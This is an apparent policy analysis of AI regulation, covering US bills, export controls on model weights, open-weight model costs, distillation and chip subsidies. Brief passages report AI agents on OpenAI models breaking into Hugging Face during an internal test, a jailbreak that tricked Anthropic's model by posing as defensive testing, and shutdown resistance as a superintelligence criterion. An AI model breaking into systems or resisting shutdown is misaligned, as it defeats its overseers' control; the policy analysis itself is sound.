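Several bills would write the government's power over models into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them: the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would prohibit some systems altogether.

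| Bill | What a developer must do | What the government can stop |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Any release without approval |
| SAFE AI | Let government evaluators test models and meet federal safety standards | Release of a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
| FRONTIER | Report incidents and undergo independent audits | Development, release or internal use that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
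| Sanders-Casar | Keep superintelligence off the market | Advanced development, until a new federal agency exists |

Of the first three, only MONITOR would require a licence for every covered release. Senator Adam Schiff announced it on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Independent organisations would do the verification. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. But developers can now release a model if officials do nothing, whereas under MONITOR they would have to wait for approval, so an understaffed regulator could hold up harmless models. Congress could reduce this problem by treating the regulator's silence after a deadline as consent, as export licensing does with the departments that review applications.

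The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, who published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a different bill with the same name.

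The draft would also let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre limit how fast a company's models improve or how many inputs go into developing them. Computing power is one of those inputs, so the centre could cap how much a single developer uses. Weitzman's argument about prices and quantities supports such a cap for large training runs. Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment (July 2028 if it became law in January 2027), but the power to issue emergency orders would take effect almost immediately.

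FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. As introduced in July, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). That is about five times the estimate for GPT-4. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would take 29 days:

10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds.

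A developer above this threshold would have to publish information about its models and report incidents. It would also need an annual independent audit if it had at least $50 million in revenue and had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. A small company that built something dangerous with less computing power would face none of these requirements. The emergency power described in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also applies only to a "frontier developer", so the threshold matters there too.

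The effect of the Sanders-Casar bill depends heavily on how it defines superintelligence. Crowell & Moring list several criteria, including the ability to accelerate AI research, to get into secured systems without authorization, and to keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. Agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, so an existing system arguably meets the criterion on unauthorized access. The ban could cover models already in use if meeting any one criterion were enough, but it might take effect too late if a system had to meet all of them.

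A government could also license companies instead of models. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposal would require AI companies to hold a public charter, renewed every ten years, and Congress would have to approve charters for companies worth $1 billion or more (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026)). Such a charter could govern how a company behaves between releases, but new models come out far more often than every ten years, so the proposal also requires federal approval of high-risk systems before release.

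A system that licenses only releases would not cover accidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which began during an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, two representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)), so it would probably not have applied to the break-in that prompted it. FRONTIER's emergency power and SAFE AI's tests both cover internal use, so they are better suited to this kind of accident.

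None of these bills is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then has to start again. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats for Democrats in the next Congress. That is enough to pass a bill in the House without Republican help, but not to override a presidential veto, and Trump has opposed measures that might slow the industry.

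### Published criteria or official discretion?

In June, Anthropic asked for a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In October, Politico published the company's draft bill, which would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026)).

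If Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is right, the June order would have easily failed this test, because a few minor software flaws don't threaten $1 billion in damage. Such a strict test appeals to developers, but officials who suspect a serious danger might have to wait until they can prove it. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now.

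The word "imminent" causes most of the difficulty. It suits a recall, where stopping the model hurts people who depend on it, but it is too strict before release. Stopping a model is worthwhile if

reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm > daily cost of stopping × number of days.

Suppose a recall costs users $50 million a day and lasts 18 days, or $900 million in total. To be worth it, the recall would have to cut the chance of a $10 billion disaster by at least 9 percentage points. Before release, nobody has built anything on the model, so an 18-day delay might cost only $5 million a day, or $90 million in total. A reduction of 0.9 percentage points would then be enough. These figures are invented, but the lower cost of acting before release is a good reason to require less evidence for delaying a release than for recalling a model.

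Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since asked for more regulation than the October draft seemed to offer. On 30 November he proposed mandatory risk assessments before training, government authority to block unsafe models, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to build its successor (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*). Casar replied that slowing development was not enough.

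Publishing criteria can make them easier to evade. A developer could train a model to score just below a published limit on a test of hacking ability, much as Nvidia designed the H20 around the chip thresholds. A regulator could publish the kinds of harm it considers and the evidence it needs, but keep the individual test questions secret so that developers know the standard but can't train on the questions.

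### Nationality or use?

Export law pushed the government towards restricting access by nationality in its June order, but nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. A jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, and most foreign users are harmless. On 26 June the government began to rely less on nationality, letting foreign employees of approved institutions use Mythos.

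A licence based on use would instead restrict what the model does for people. It could require a developer to block certain requests, watch for misuse and report it. Hosted models suit this approach because every request passes through the developer's computers. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks.

But good and bad uses are hard to tell apart in cybersecurity. Someone who asks a model to find flaws may want to repair them or exploit them. The Chinese group in Woodward and Rogoyski's account tricked Anthropic's model by describing the work as defensive testing. Identity checks would have made that lie riskier, although state hackers can obtain false identities or work through American companies.

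The two approaches work better together. The public could use a model with strong safeguards, while organisations that need its full hacking abilities for defence would have to prove who they are and what they do. Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos followed this pattern before the government stepped in. This arrangement fails if a jailbreak unlocks the restricted abilities in the public version, which is why the quality of the evidence mattered so much in June.

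### Appeals, allies and sudden withdrawal

Anthropic had no practical way to contest the order before complying. It could have applied for licences, but an application can take 90 days and Fable had reached hundreds of millions of people. The 2018 act's limits on court challenges also applied. The company instead negotiated with the department that had issued the order, which could demand commitments about unrelated future models.

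Congress could let officials suspend a model immediately in an emergency, but make the suspension expire after two weeks unless they presented their evidence to an independent panel. The panel could review classified evidence in private, as courts already do. Customers would also need some notice when the danger isn't immediate, since a hospital that has built software around a model may need weeks to test a replacement.

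The June order did more damage abroad because it had no exemption for allies. The British government's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards, yet British customers lost the model along with everyone else. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and governments in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy. The first exemption didn't restore their access, because it covered only US institutions.

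An exemption based only on a customer's country would be too loose, though. Semafor reports that US officials were concerned about partners with close links to China that already had access to Mythos, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Approving individual organisations in allied countries would address that concern but would require more paperwork. Some governments may also want a firm promise of continued access, which they wouldn't get from a licence that Washington can revoke at any time.

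Customers who can't rely on an American model may switch to an open-weight one, which nobody can turn off remotely, but they would give up a good deal of ability. In July 2026 British and American government testers tried Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, on 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in browser software. It never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models averaged about 20 successes. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would see a smaller difference. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, against six or seven times for the strongest closed models. A company that mainly needs help with routine programming might accept the weaker model to avoid losing access.

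## What can still reach model weights that can be copied?

Once a developer has published a model's weights, no government can get them back. Governments can still affect how many chips people have to run the model, but that restricts large services much more than small groups. They have stronger levers before publication, while only the developer has the weights. The United States created one general control of that kind in January 2025, never enforced it, and removed it in November 2026.

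### Held, stolen or published

While only the developer holds the weights, a government has one known company to deal with. The government can require an export licence for the weights, set security conditions, make the company liable for harm, or pay it to publish the weights or keep them private. It can also restrict access to the hosted model, as the US government did in June 2026.

Theft weakens control less than publication does. A thief who wants an advantage over rivals has good reason to keep the copy private, so there may be only one new holder, who needs chips to use the weights. A public leak weakens control much more. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had put them on a file-sharing network. Meta got some links taken down, but the copies kept circulating.

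| Who has the weights | Levers that still work | What a government can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Only the developer | Licences, security conditions, liability, payment | Guarantee that nobody steals them |
| The developer and a thief | Refusing the thief chips and hosting, prosecution | Check that the thief has deleted every copy |
| Anyone | Limits on chips, rules for hosting companies and commercial users | Recall the file |

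### Classification 4E091

The only general US control on weights was export classification 4E091, part of the abandoned Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) argued that diversion is an even greater risk with weights than with chips, because a thief can copy weights and send them anywhere in the world instantly.

The classification covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) traces this threshold to an executive order by President Biden. A company needed a licence to send such weights to any country, but companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries had an exemption for most destinations. An American developer could put its model in its own data centre in Brazil, subject to security conditions, but would have needed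 a licence to give the weights to a Brazilian company. Brazilian customers could still use the model over the internet, because the rule put no new restrictions on hosted access.

The American control exempted open-weight models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain that it also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, even if they were above the threshold. This made sense, because there is little point in guarding a model's weights when anyone can download a better model. But a foreign company could reduce the number of closed models the control covered by releasing a stronger open-weight model.

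Gupta and Reddie object to the threshold itself, because the number of operations used in training is a poor measure of danger. Ukraine's military uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. A rule about frontier weights would not cover these models. The threshold is easier to defend for choosing which models to test, since officials can know the number of operations before training ends.

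Companies never had to apply for a licence under 4E091, so there is no evidence of how the control would have worked. Holland & Knight describe the November 2026 rule as removing the control on "Super Intelligence (SI) model weights". That control is 4E091. Some accounts of the 2026 rule write "Super Intelligence" where the earlier text had "artificial intelligence".

### The encryption rules of the 1990s

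The closest precedent is the US attempt to control encryption software. In the early 1990s American law treated strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it required a State Department licence. Companies could get approval fairly easily for products with 40-bit keys. Such a key has 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible values, few enough for a determined attacker to try them all. In 1995 a French researcher did so in eight days, mostly on ordinary workstations. Netscape offered Americans a browser with 128-bit keys and gave most foreigners the 40-bit version.

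Strong encryption spread abroad despite export controls. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charges. The controls didn't apply to printed books, so PGP's supporters published its source code as a book, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into computers.

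President Clinton transferred control of commercial encryption to the Commerce Department in late 1996. (The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* still lists his order among its legal authorities.) In January 2000 the department let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review. It also let programmers post source code online if they notified the government. By then American software companies were complaining of sales lost to foreign competitors, and federal judges had ruled that source code was protected speech.

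The encryption export rules mostly affected people they weren't aimed at. Netscape obeyed them, so its ordinary foreign customers got weak security, while a foreign spy or criminal could download PGP. Licences for model weights could go wrong in the same way if equally good models were available elsewhere.

There are two reasons to expect a control on weights to work better than one on encryption software. A competent programmer abroad could write an encryption program from published mathematics, but rebuilding a frontier model takes a large training cluster. The encryption program PGP also ran on a home computer, but the largest models can't.

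### How many chips does Kimi K3 need?

The Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Lv (2026) confirms the release in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

To run the model quickly, an operator has to fit all its weights into the chips' memory. An H200 has 141 gigabytes. At one byte per parameter the weights take up 2.8 terabytes, so the minimum is

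2,800 ÷ 141 ≈ 19.9, or 20 chips.

The weights take up 1.4 terabytes at half a byte per parameter, which just fits on 10 chips. The published file uses about 0.56 bytes per parameter and needs 12 chips.

In practice, running the model takes 16 H200 chips, because H200 servers usually hold eight chips and the model also needs memory for the text it is working on. One user reported on the page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* that the model, running on two such servers, produced about 17 tokens per second for a single request and 147 per second for 54 requests at once. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), a set of instructions for a popular program that runs models, recommends two H200 servers.

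Most individuals cannot afford sixteen chips, but a company, a university or a well-funded criminal group can. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, they cost $768 a day to rent. At 147 tokens per second, they would produce 12.7 million tokens a day, which Moonshot sells for about $190. Running the model privately therefore costs roughly four times as much at that speed, though the speed was still rising as the user added requests. In return for the extra money, no outside company monitors or refuses the operator's requests.

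The November 2026 rule on remote access would not stop this, because its threshold lets a Chinese customer rent, without a licence, enough H200s to run 47 copies of K3.

Chip controls have more effect on scale. A service answering 100,000 people at once would need about 1,850 copies of K3, at 54 requests per copy, or nearly 30,000 H200s. Newer chips and better software would reduce that number, but a country short of chips would still struggle to offer K3 to its whole population or run millions of AI agents. Further training also takes chips, and it can improve a model. Moonshot developed Kimi K3.1 Pro from K3 without adding parameters, and it scored 3.5 points higher than K3 in *JFinBench* (2026), a test based on Japanese financial exams.

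How much chip controls can limit the harm from a published model therefore depends on the kind of harm as much as on the model's size. They could limit mass surveillance, which needs a model to run constantly on a huge amount of data. They would do little against someone who needs only a few good answers about a pathogen, or a single successful break-in. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre put the cost of one full attempt at a simulated corporate attack at about £65 with the best public models of early 2026.

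The hardware requirement also falls over time. On the same Japanese exams, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat several open-weight models with a trillion parameters, although it has about half as many. At half a byte each, its roughly 500 billion parameters take up about 250 gigabytes, which fits on two H200s.

### Levers before publication

Weights are large files, which makes their theft easier to slow down than the theft of encryption software was. Sending K3's 1.56 terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about three and a half hours. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, it takes more than 14 days, which gives security staff time to notice. The limit need not hurt customers, because answers are mostly text, which takes up very little space. An employee could still walk out with the weights on a portable drive, so the developer also has to restrict who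 can copy them.

Developers will probably spend too little on securing their model weights if governments leave the decision to them. A company whose weights are stolen loses revenue, but it doesn't bear all the harm if the thief uses the model for cyberattacks. Governments can correct this by making strong security a condition of a licence or a public contract. The storage conditions in the Diffusion Rule would have done so for weights kept abroad, but the largest collection of American weights is presumably in the United States, where an export rule doesn't govern storage.

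Liability gives a developer a reason to think about harm to others before it publishes. The difficulty is that the company may never pay. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage, which is an expected harm of $100 million. The company has only $1 billion, and victims can prove the connection half the time. Its expected payment is

1% × 50% × $1 billion = $5 million,

or a twentieth of the expected harm. Compulsory insurance would raise the amount available to victims, but it wouldn't help them prove which model an attacker had used. Broad liability could also deter a university from publishing a harmless model, because a university can't easily afford even a lawsuit that it wins.

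A government can make publishing a model a condition of public funding, or it can compensate a company for keeping a dangerous model closed. But companies could then threaten to publish in order to be paid. Paying for a temporary delay would cost less and be easier to justify, especially if software companies used the time to fix flaws the model had found.

The price would depend on what the developer expects to gain from openness. Moonshot's licence for K3 requires hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement before any commercial use if they and their affiliates have more than $20 million in annual revenue. By the day of the release, seven providers were already offering the model through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Publication thus lets a company with few chips have its model run on other companies' chips, and the developer may collect fees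 from the largest of those companies. The licence also shows that a publisher can keep some control over businesses that obey contracts, though it won't restrain criminals.

None of these measures gives the US government much influence over a developer in Beijing. The British and American governments published their tests of K3's hacking ability on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. They had time to find a serious danger, but only China could have ordered Moonshot to delay the release.

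### Distillation

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without getting its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models.

DeepSeek's paper on R1, published that month, shows how well the method can work. The company trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1. One with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition. The same starting model solved 47% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead, without R1's answers.

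Collecting the answers is cheap. If each of 800,000 examples averages 5,000 tokens, the total is 4 billion tokens, which would cost $60,000 at K3's price of $15 per million. Even at ten times that price, the $600,000 bill would be far less than the cost of DeepSeek-V3's training run, which comes to $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. Raising the price to prevent distillation would drive away ordinary customers long before it stopped a rival laboratory.

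Limits on each account don't work well either. A rival that spreads 4 billion tokens over 1,000 accounts uses 4 million on each, which looks like normal business use. Identity checks would make the accounts harder to open. Developers can also hide the model's intermediate reasoning, which is especially useful for training. Some members of Congress want to treat this kind of copying as industrial espionage, but prosecutors would have trouble reaching a company abroad.

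Classification 4E091 would not have prevented distillation, because it controlled the weights but not hosted access to the model. Chip controls still help somewhat, because a rival needs a capable model to start from and enough chips to train it. Distillation mostly teaches what the original model was asked about, so it can help a rival catch up with the leader but is unlikely to put it ahead.

### The case for publishing

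Publishing weights has large benefits, and the strongest come from the same lack of control that worries governments. At the G7 summit in June 2026, President Macron warned of the damage if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch", as quoted in National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. A hospital with a downloaded model doesn't face that risk and can keep patients' records on its own computers.

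Outside researchers can also study an open model in ways a hosted service doesn't allow. Other developers can adapt it, and cheap open models put pressure on the prices of closed ones, as *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* points out. Gupta and Reddie add that rules based on computing power favour large companies, which can afford the paperwork, and leave poorer countries dependent on foreign services.

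These benefits are enough to justify publishing most models. The relevant risk is what a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models. A model no more capable than last year's open ones adds very little risk, whatever it cost to train. The added risk is much greater when a model can do something dangerous for the first time, and the developer can't withdraw it if the tests turn out to be wrong. K3 seems closer to the low-risk case for hacking, since it was well behind the best closed models. But it was ahead of every earlier open-weight model in the hacking test, and its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

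## What do subsidies change, and what can be asked in return?

A government can attach conditions to a subsidy. By July 2026 the United States had awarded almost $32 billion in grants for chip factories and their suppliers. By April it had paid out $13.1 billion, 60% of it to Intel, which no longer has to finish its factories to keep the money. Subsidies for using computing power are much smaller, but they reach people who could never afford their own cluster.

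### Paying producers and paying users

A subsidy for a chip factory mainly changes where companies make chips. Chips are cheap to ship, so a university in Arizona pays about the same for a chip made in Arizona as for one made in Taiwan. World prices fall only if the subsidy adds factories instead of moving them, and even then only after years of construction.

A subsidy for use immediately lowers the price for the users a government chooses, but it doesn't create any chips. Suppose data centres rent out all 1,000 of their chips at $2 an hour, and a government starts paying half the bill for universities. If the universities take 200 more chips, rents rise until other customers give up 200, so part of the subsidy goes to the owners of the chips. Total use grows only when higher rents lead someone to build more.

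### The CHIPS Act

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $39 billion for grants, loans and loan guarantees to companies that make chips, or chipmaking materials and equipment, in the United States. It also created a tax credit worth 25% of the cost of a chip factory. Congress raised the credit to 35% in 2025 for facilities that enter service after that year. A company can take the credit in cash if it owes too little tax to use it.

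Tech Times' *Chip Industry Presses Congress to Extend the Tax Credit Anchoring $640 Billion* (2026) estimates that building a chip factory costs at least 30% more in the United States than in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore. At a 30% premium, a factory that costs $10 billion in Taiwan would cost $13 billion in Arizona. If the whole cost qualifies, a 25% credit reduces that to $9.75 billion and a 35% credit to $8.45 billion. On these figures, the original 25% credit was enough to close the gap without any grant, though higher running costs could still favour Taiwan.

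The grants involve more supervision. The Commerce Department pays in instalments as a company reaches agreed milestones, such as finishing a building or producing a minimum number of chips. *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, explains that each milestone has an expected date, which the company can miss without penalty, and a later due date, after which it loses that instalment. Each project also has a clawback date, and if the company hasn't finished by then, Commerce can demand its earlier payments back.

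Excluding Intel, eleven companies had received payments for 24 milestones by April 2026. They reached about half of these by the expected date and all by the due date. Another 125 milestones were in progress, nine of them behind schedule.

These results look better than the construction record, because many companies had already postponed their factories before they signed. Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) traces the changes:

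| Factory | First planned opening | Later date | Reasons reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona (first) | 2024 | 2025 | Too few specialised workers |
| TSMC, Arizona (second) | 2026 | 2028, then 2027 | Uncertain funding, then strong AI demand |
| Samsung, Texas | 2024 | 2025 | Slow federal funding |
| Intel, Ohio | 2026 | 2030 | Too little demand from customers |
| Micron, New York | 2028 | 2030 | Shortages of labour and supplies, environmental review |

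Subsidies don't easily fix most of these problems. They can pay to train workers, but training takes time, and they can't provide Intel with customers. TSMC brought forward its second Arizona factory because AI companies wanted more chips. The Arizona site already makes wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell processors.

The slow grant process also caused some of the delays it was supposed to prevent, because companies that expected a grant had good reason to wait for it. President Biden signed the act in August 2022, but Commerce did not announce its first final award until September 2024.

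### The ten-year limit on expansion in China

For ten years after an award, a recipient can't materially expand chip production in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. NIST's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), the rule that implements this limit, makes exceptions for older types of chip. A recipient can expand existing factories that make these chips and build new ones that mainly serve the local market.

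An expansion is material if a new production line or other added space raises capacity by more than 5% above the level in the funding agreement. A factory with an agreed capacity of 100,000 wafers a month could add up to 5,000. The original definition mentioned only existing factories, which seemed to leave recipients free to build new ones. A correction in the Federal Register in December 2023 extended the definition to new factories.

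A recipient must notify Commerce before any significant expansion in these countries, even one it thinks is exempt. Commerce can reclaim the full award if the recipient breaks the limit or knowingly shares sensitive chip technology with a forbidden foreign partner, through joint research or a licence. The tax credit has a similar ten-year limit.

These conditions let Washington influence foreign companies without any dispute over how far American law extends, whereas the November 2026 rule on rented computing has a doubtful legal basis. Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korean companies with large factories in China, accepted the limit in return for up to $4.7 billion and $958 million respectively. But the limit covers only where recipients make chips, so they can still sell them to anyone the export rules allow.

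### From grants to shares

In August 2025 the US government agreed to release $8.9 billion that it had awarded Intel but not yet paid, in return for 9.9% of the company. Of this, $5.7 billion was left from a $7.9 billion factory grant and $3.2 billion was from a defence programme for secure chips.

It also dropped every milestone that Intel hadn't reached. Under the new terms, Intel's projects count as complete once it has spent $7.865 billion, the amount of the factory grant, on eligible costs. Intel had already spent that much, so Commerce declared all six projects complete. Intel no longer has to report progress on the old milestones. It doesn't expect to open the Ohio factory until 2030.

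The shares may prove a good investment, but they are a poor substitute for milestone payments, which reward a company for building a factory. A shareholder may gain more if the company cancels an unprofitable factory. The new agreement does discourage Intel from selling its manufacturing business, because the government can buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share if Intel's stake in that business falls below 51%.

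Commerce has since asked new recipients for shares too. USA Rare Earth received a $277 million grant and gave the government shares worth $277 million. Such a deal subsidizes the company only if private investors would have paid less for the shares.

China has relied on shares from the start. Its national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, buys stakes in chipmakers and their suppliers. It raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, a total of nearly $100 billion. The American grants and tax credit come to about $110 billion on official estimates, but the Big Fund hopes to get its money back. Chinese local governments add their own subsidies. In 2025 some provinces cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips, which need more power than Nvidia's for the same work.

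All this money has not ended China's shortage of advanced chips. That fits the earlier evidence that Chinese factories lack the right machines more than they lack cash.

### Cheap computing time

Chinese cities also subsidise the use of computing power. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) reports that Beijing offers companies 100 million yuan a year and pays up to 30% of their computing costs, while Shenzhen offers 500 million yuan and pays up to 50%.

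At a 30% subsidy rate, Beijing's budget supports 333 million yuan of computing, or about $48 million. At $2 per chip-hour, that buys 24 million hours, enough to run 2,700 H100s for a year or to repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run eight times. Shenzhen's budget would support about 8,200 H100s for a year. These are upper limits, since companies may not claim all the money.

Other governments give users access to particular machines instead of refunding part of their bills. These were the terms in 2025:

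| | Price to the user | Capacity | Who qualifies | Take-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India's AI mission | About 65 rupees ($0.75) per chip-hour | About 38,000 chips | Start-ups, researchers, students, public bodies | One start-up, Sarvam, was allotted about 4,000 H100s |
| US National AI Research Resource (pilot) | Free | Shares of computers donated by agencies and companies | US researchers and teachers | Several hundred projects |
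| EU AI gigafactories (planned) | Not yet set | Up to five sites with about 100,000 chips each | Companies and researchers in Europe | 76 proposals to build sites |

India's subsidized price would cut the cost of DeepSeek-V3's training run from $5.6 million to about $2.1 million. That could determine whether a start-up can afford to train such a model, but one large project can use up much of the supply. Sarvam's share, for example, was more than a tenth of India's chips.

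The American pilot spreads its computing more widely. Free access suits students who could not pay even half the market price, but officials must decide which projects deserve computing time. A partial refund requires less judgement from officials, because a company that pays 70% of the bill has little reason to waste computing.

The European figure measures interest among builders, so it is weak evidence of how many people will use the sites. The gigafactories are the only scheme here that could give one user a frontier-scale cluster.

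### Who gains from a compute subsidy?

Qian and colleagues model a market with one AI provider and two competing firms, such as makers of legal assistants. Each firm has the same model adapted to its own data, a process called fine-tuning. The provider does this on its own computers and hosts the results.

If a firm supplies V units of data, the quality of its product is

q = α + V,

where α is the quality of the provider's basic model. Customers care about price and quality, and they compare the two firms. Demand for firm 1 is

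1 − p₁ − θₚ(p₁ − p₂) + q₁ + θ_q(q₁ − q₂),

where p is a firm's price, and θₚ and θ_q measure how readily customers switch firms over price and quality. Fine-tuning costs the provider c_F × V² in computing for each firm, and preparing the data costs the firm c_V × V². The provider first sets its charges for fine-tuning and for use of the finished model. The firms then choose how much data to supply, and finally they set their prices.

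A subsidy pays part of the provider's computing bill. The provider then charges firms less for fine-tuning, so they use more data and their products improve. Customers always gain, but they gain more than the subsidy costs only if c_F + 2c_V is below a threshold. When computing and data are expensive, the firms add little data, and the government mostly pays for work the firms would have done anyway.

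Suppose α = 9, θₚ = 1, θ_q = 7/6 and c_V = 0.7, which puts the threshold at 2. The equations then give:

| Computing cost c_F | Share subsidised | Customers' gain | Provider's gain | Two firms' gain | Public cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 3.35 | 2.86 | 0.71 | 3.20 |
| 0.2 | 100% | 7.84 | 6.49 | 1.88 | 8.26 |
| 1.6 | 50% | 4.51 | 4.97 | −0.28 | 7.56 |

In the first row, c_F + 2c_V is 1.6, which is below the threshold, and customers gain slightly more from the subsidy than it costs the government. Prices rise from 7.86 to 8.00, but quality improves from 12.57 to 13.00. A subsidy that covers the full cost is too large, because the government spends more on the extra fine-tuning than customers gain from it.

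In the last row, where c_F + 2c_V is 3.0, the subsidy costs far more than customers gain. It even hurts the two firms, which spend more on data to keep up with each other. The provider benefits in every case, so an AI company's support for compute subsidies is weak evidence that the public would benefit.

The conclusion also depends on counting only customers' gains, as Qian and colleagues do. If the provider's profits are included, the gains in the last row come to 9.2, more than the public cost of 7.56. A government that taxes those profits might therefore accept a subsidy that costs more than customers gain from it.

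The paper's policy advice partly contradicts its result. It recommends compute subsidies for fields such as healthcare and finance, where data is expensive to prepare, but its proof shows that high data costs make the subsidy less worthwhile.

The model rests on several other assumptions:

- The firms have only one provider. If they could switch to a rival or to an open-weight model, the provider would have less power to set its charges, and the subsidy's benefits would be divided differently.
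- The provider can always get more chips. In a shortage the subsidy would push up rents, as in the university example.
- Answering customers' questions costs the provider nothing. In practice inference takes a lot of computing.
- Better products do no harm. In the first row customers gain only 0.15 more than the public cost, and the subsidy adds 0.86 units of fine-tuning. If each extra unit did more than about 0.17 of harm through misuse, it would wipe out that net benefit.

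### Conditions and the need for money

A government could make subsidised computing conditional on safety tests before release, protection of the model's weights, reports on large training runs, or keeping the work in a particular country. A recipient that cares only about money will comply as long as

money still to come + chance of enforcement × money the government can reclaim > cost of complying.

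Suppose a company receives $100 million of computing in instalments and promises safety tests that would cost it $30 million in delays. Before the first instalment, it has $100 million to lose. After the last, it has received everything, and if the chance of having to repay the $100 million is 10%, its expected loss is only $10 million. That is less than the tests would cost, so it would do better to skip them. The government could prevent this by holding back $40 million until the company had finished the tests.

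A government has good reason to subsidise computing time instead of buying chips for a company, because it can then stop the next month's access, as a commercial cloud provider can.

Subsidy conditions work poorly on the richest developers, because they can refuse the money. Beijing's annual subsidy budget of about $14 million would cover about 2% of the cost of a cluster of 20,000 H100s, which is about $600 million. A company that can pay for the cluster won't delay a profitable model for a share of that budget. Safety conditions on small grants could therefore burden universities and start-ups, which would accept them but are the least likely to train the most dangerous models.

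Governments also change the terms after an award. Between January 2025 and April 2026, the US Commerce Department renegotiated agreements with 14 recipients of chip subsidies. According to the Government Accountability Office, some changes removed requirements to provide childcare for employees, and others dropped agreements to share unusually high profits with the government.

Recipients face a similar risk. In August 2025 Commerce cancelled a $7.4 billion award to Natcast, a non-profit organisation it had chosen to run a national chip research centre, because it had decided that Natcast's creation was illegal. GAO estimates that at least two years of planning time and $64.1 million were lost as a result. A company will ask for more money, or accept fewer conditions, if it thinks the next administration may not pay.

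### Tax breaks for data centres

Tax breaks reach the large developers that small grants can't influence. Many US states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. At a 6% rate, the exemption saves $36 million on a $600 million cluster, and the operator saves again whenever it replaces the chips. Conditions on the exemption could therefore last longer than those on a single grant.

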